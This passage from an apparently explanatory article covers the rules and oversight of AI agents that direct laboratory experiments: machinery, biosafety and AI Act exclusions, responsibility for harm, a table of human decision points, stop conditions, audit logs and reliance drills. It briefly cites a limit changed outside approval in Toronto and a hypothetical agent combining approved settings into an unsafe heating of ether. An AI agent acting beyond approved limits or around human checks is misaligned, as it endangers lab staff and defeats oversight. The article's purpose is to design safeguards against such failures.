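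Machinery rules mainly place duties on manufacturers. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, excludes machinery specially designed and built for research and used temporarily in a laboratory. The regulation would normally cover a commercial robot arm but may not cover a rig that a research group builds for one project.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has long required institutions that receive its funding for genetic engineering to have a biosafety committee, which must approve some experiments before they begin. Its guidelines make the principal investigator responsible for compliance. Private laboratories without NIH funding may not have to follow the guidelines. If an AI agent can change the gene or the organism, the committee needs to review the whole range of possible changes or approve each one separately.

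The EU AI Act excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A custom laboratory agent may qualify, but a general model such as GPT-5 doesn't, because people use it for many other purposes. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can understand, override and stop them, and it explicitly mentions automation bias. Even without the research exclusion, this article would apply to a laboratory agent only if the agent counted as high-risk, for example as a safety component of certain machinery. China's interim rules on generative AI also exclude scientific research, according to Leonel da Silva and colleagues.

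Companies that make medicines have stricter duties. The FDA's rule on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, requires secure, time-stamped audit trails. Cong told GEN that it is still unclear how companies should preserve and report AI's role in an experiment when they apply to regulators.

Governments are paying for more AI-directed research. In November 2025, a US executive order launched the Genesis Mission and directed the Department of Energy to review its robotic laboratories' ability to run AI-directed experiments. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) is a two-year roadmap from researchers in the field. Leonel da Silva and colleagues argue that funding has moved faster than guidance on responsible use, and suggest requiring grant applicants to explain how people will oversee the work.

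### Who answers for an experiment nobody chose

People decide to run the loop, connect it to the equipment and set its limits, even if nobody chose a particular experiment. The law assigns duties to people and organisations, so an agent can't take over those duties. The employer is responsible for workers' safety, and in NIH-funded work the principal investigator is responsible for compliance with the biosafety guidelines. Hung and colleagues note that scientists remain responsible for scientific conclusions even when robots do the experiments. In a cloud laboratory, the provider is responsible for its own staff, and its contract with the customer may divide other duties between them.

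Responsibility is hardest to assign when the harm happens within approved limits. Suppose a researcher approves a list of solvents and a list of temperatures, and the agent combines them to heat an open vessel of ether, as in the earlier example. The researcher approved an unsafe combination, the safety officer didn't notice it, and the developer supplied software that didn't check for it. The employer still has to answer to the safety regulator. A court would probably divide the blame among the others according to what each could have foreseen and what they had agreed to check.

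Blaming the researcher just for signing would be unfair if the approval screen showed the two lists but not the dangerous combinations. An approval means little unless the person giving it has the relevant information, enough time and the authority to refuse.

### Who should decide, and when to stop

The evidence supports giving people a few important decisions and keeping them out of routine ones.

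| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| The objective, and the measurement that stands in for it | Principal investigator |
| Permitted materials, conditions and safety limits | Safety officer, with a second person checking what was entered |
| Any change to an approved limit | The people who approved the original |
| A new hazardous procedure or the first scale-up | An experienced scientist who is present for the run |
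| Restarting after a safety stop | A trained person who has inspected the equipment |
| Accepting a result for publication | Principal investigator, after a review by someone outside the campaign |

The agent can choose everything else within the limits. The third row is meant to prevent changes outside the approval process, such as the change to the injection limit in Toronto. In a small laboratory, one person may fill several of these roles, but someone else still needs to do the second check and the outside review.

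Helleckes and colleagues recommend a human checkpoint whenever measurements fall outside the expected range. That won't catch a wrong reading that looks normal, so a run should also stop when:

- two independent measurements disagree, such as a vessel's weight and the recorded volume of its contents
- a reference sample drifts past a limit set beforehand
- a safety sensor, camera or log stops working
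- the number of automatic recoveries passes a daily limit
- the agent asks for a material or action outside the approved plan
- nobody answers an urgent alert within a set time.

"Stop" has to mean a safe state that someone has tested for that particular experiment.

An auditor must be able to reconstruct each decision. Helleckes and colleagues recommend a log of what the system measured, what it proposed and what it carried out. The laboratory should also keep the version of the model, its instructions and the data it had when it chose each experiment, because the laboratory may be unable to rerun the model later if the developer withdraws it. The log should also include rejected designs, failed runs and discarded plates.

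The record should also show what people did, including who approved each limit, what the approval screen showed them, how long each alert went unanswered and each time someone touched the equipment. Labs should make raw data available to outsiders where possible, since published data let other chemists find A-Lab's errors.

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes testing whether people notice mistakes in an AI's work. In a laboratory, a colleague could occasionally add a simulated unsafe experiment to the plans awaiting approval, while software keeps it from reaching the equipment. If reviewers approve most of these experiments, the laboratory should require fewer approvals, improve the information on the screen or have software do the check.
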